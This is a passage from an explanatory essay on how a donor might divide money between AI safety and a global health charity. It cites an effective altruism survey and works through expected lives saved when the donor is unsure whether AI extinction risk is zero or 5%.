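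People in effective altruism are more evenly divided. In the movement's 2024 survey, 35% of the about 1,850 people who rated causes called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty, 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity. On average, respondents would give about 37% of the movement's resources to helping people in the near term, 35% to long-term causes and 24% to helping animals in the near term.

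The more engaged respondents gave long-term causes 39%, compared with 30% from the less engaged. The more engaged group may have thought harder about the arguments, or people who already found those arguments convincing may have been more likely to stay involved. Either way, the survey measures what people want to fund and is weak evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### A donor who is unsure about the zero

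Suppose a donor thinks the risk of AI extinction is equally likely to be zero or 5%. The table shows how many lives $1 billion would save in expectation. It uses the earlier example, in which a health charity saves a life for $5,000 and only people now alive count.

| Where the money goes | If the risk is zero | If the risk is 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI safety | 0 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
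| All to the health charity | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Half to each | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

The averages are equal because the donor's overall credence is 2.5%, the break-even level. Splitting the money doesn't reduce the expected benefit, and it guarantees that some of the money does good even if the risk is zero.

At other credences, splitting the money saves fewer lives on average than giving it all to the better option. For a donor who is 80% sure of zero and has an overall credence of 1%, AI safety saves 80,000 lives on average. Giving 80% of the money to health and 20% to AI safety saves 176,000 on average, 12% fewer than giving everything to health. The donor might accept that loss to avoid relying on one view.

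If a funder's budget is large, diminishing returns in higher-ranked causes can make some AI work worth funding. 80,000 Hours also points out that exploring a new problem produces information that other people can use. A funder that keeps a small AI programme will find it easier to expand that programme if the evidence changes.

Splitting donations makes more sense when a donor is unsure about values than when they are unsure about facts. Someone who doesn't know how much a hen's suffering matters may have no common unit for comparing hens with people, and they can split the money so that no single view determines where it all goes. Doubt about AI extinction is about facts, so the donor can average the possible risks into a single probability. Someone who is 80% sure the risk is zero should still use a figure above zero, because the other 20% raises the average.

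A person giving $1,000 has less reason to split it, because large funders already support every cause in the comparison. That donor can give the whole amount to the cause they think those funders neglect most.
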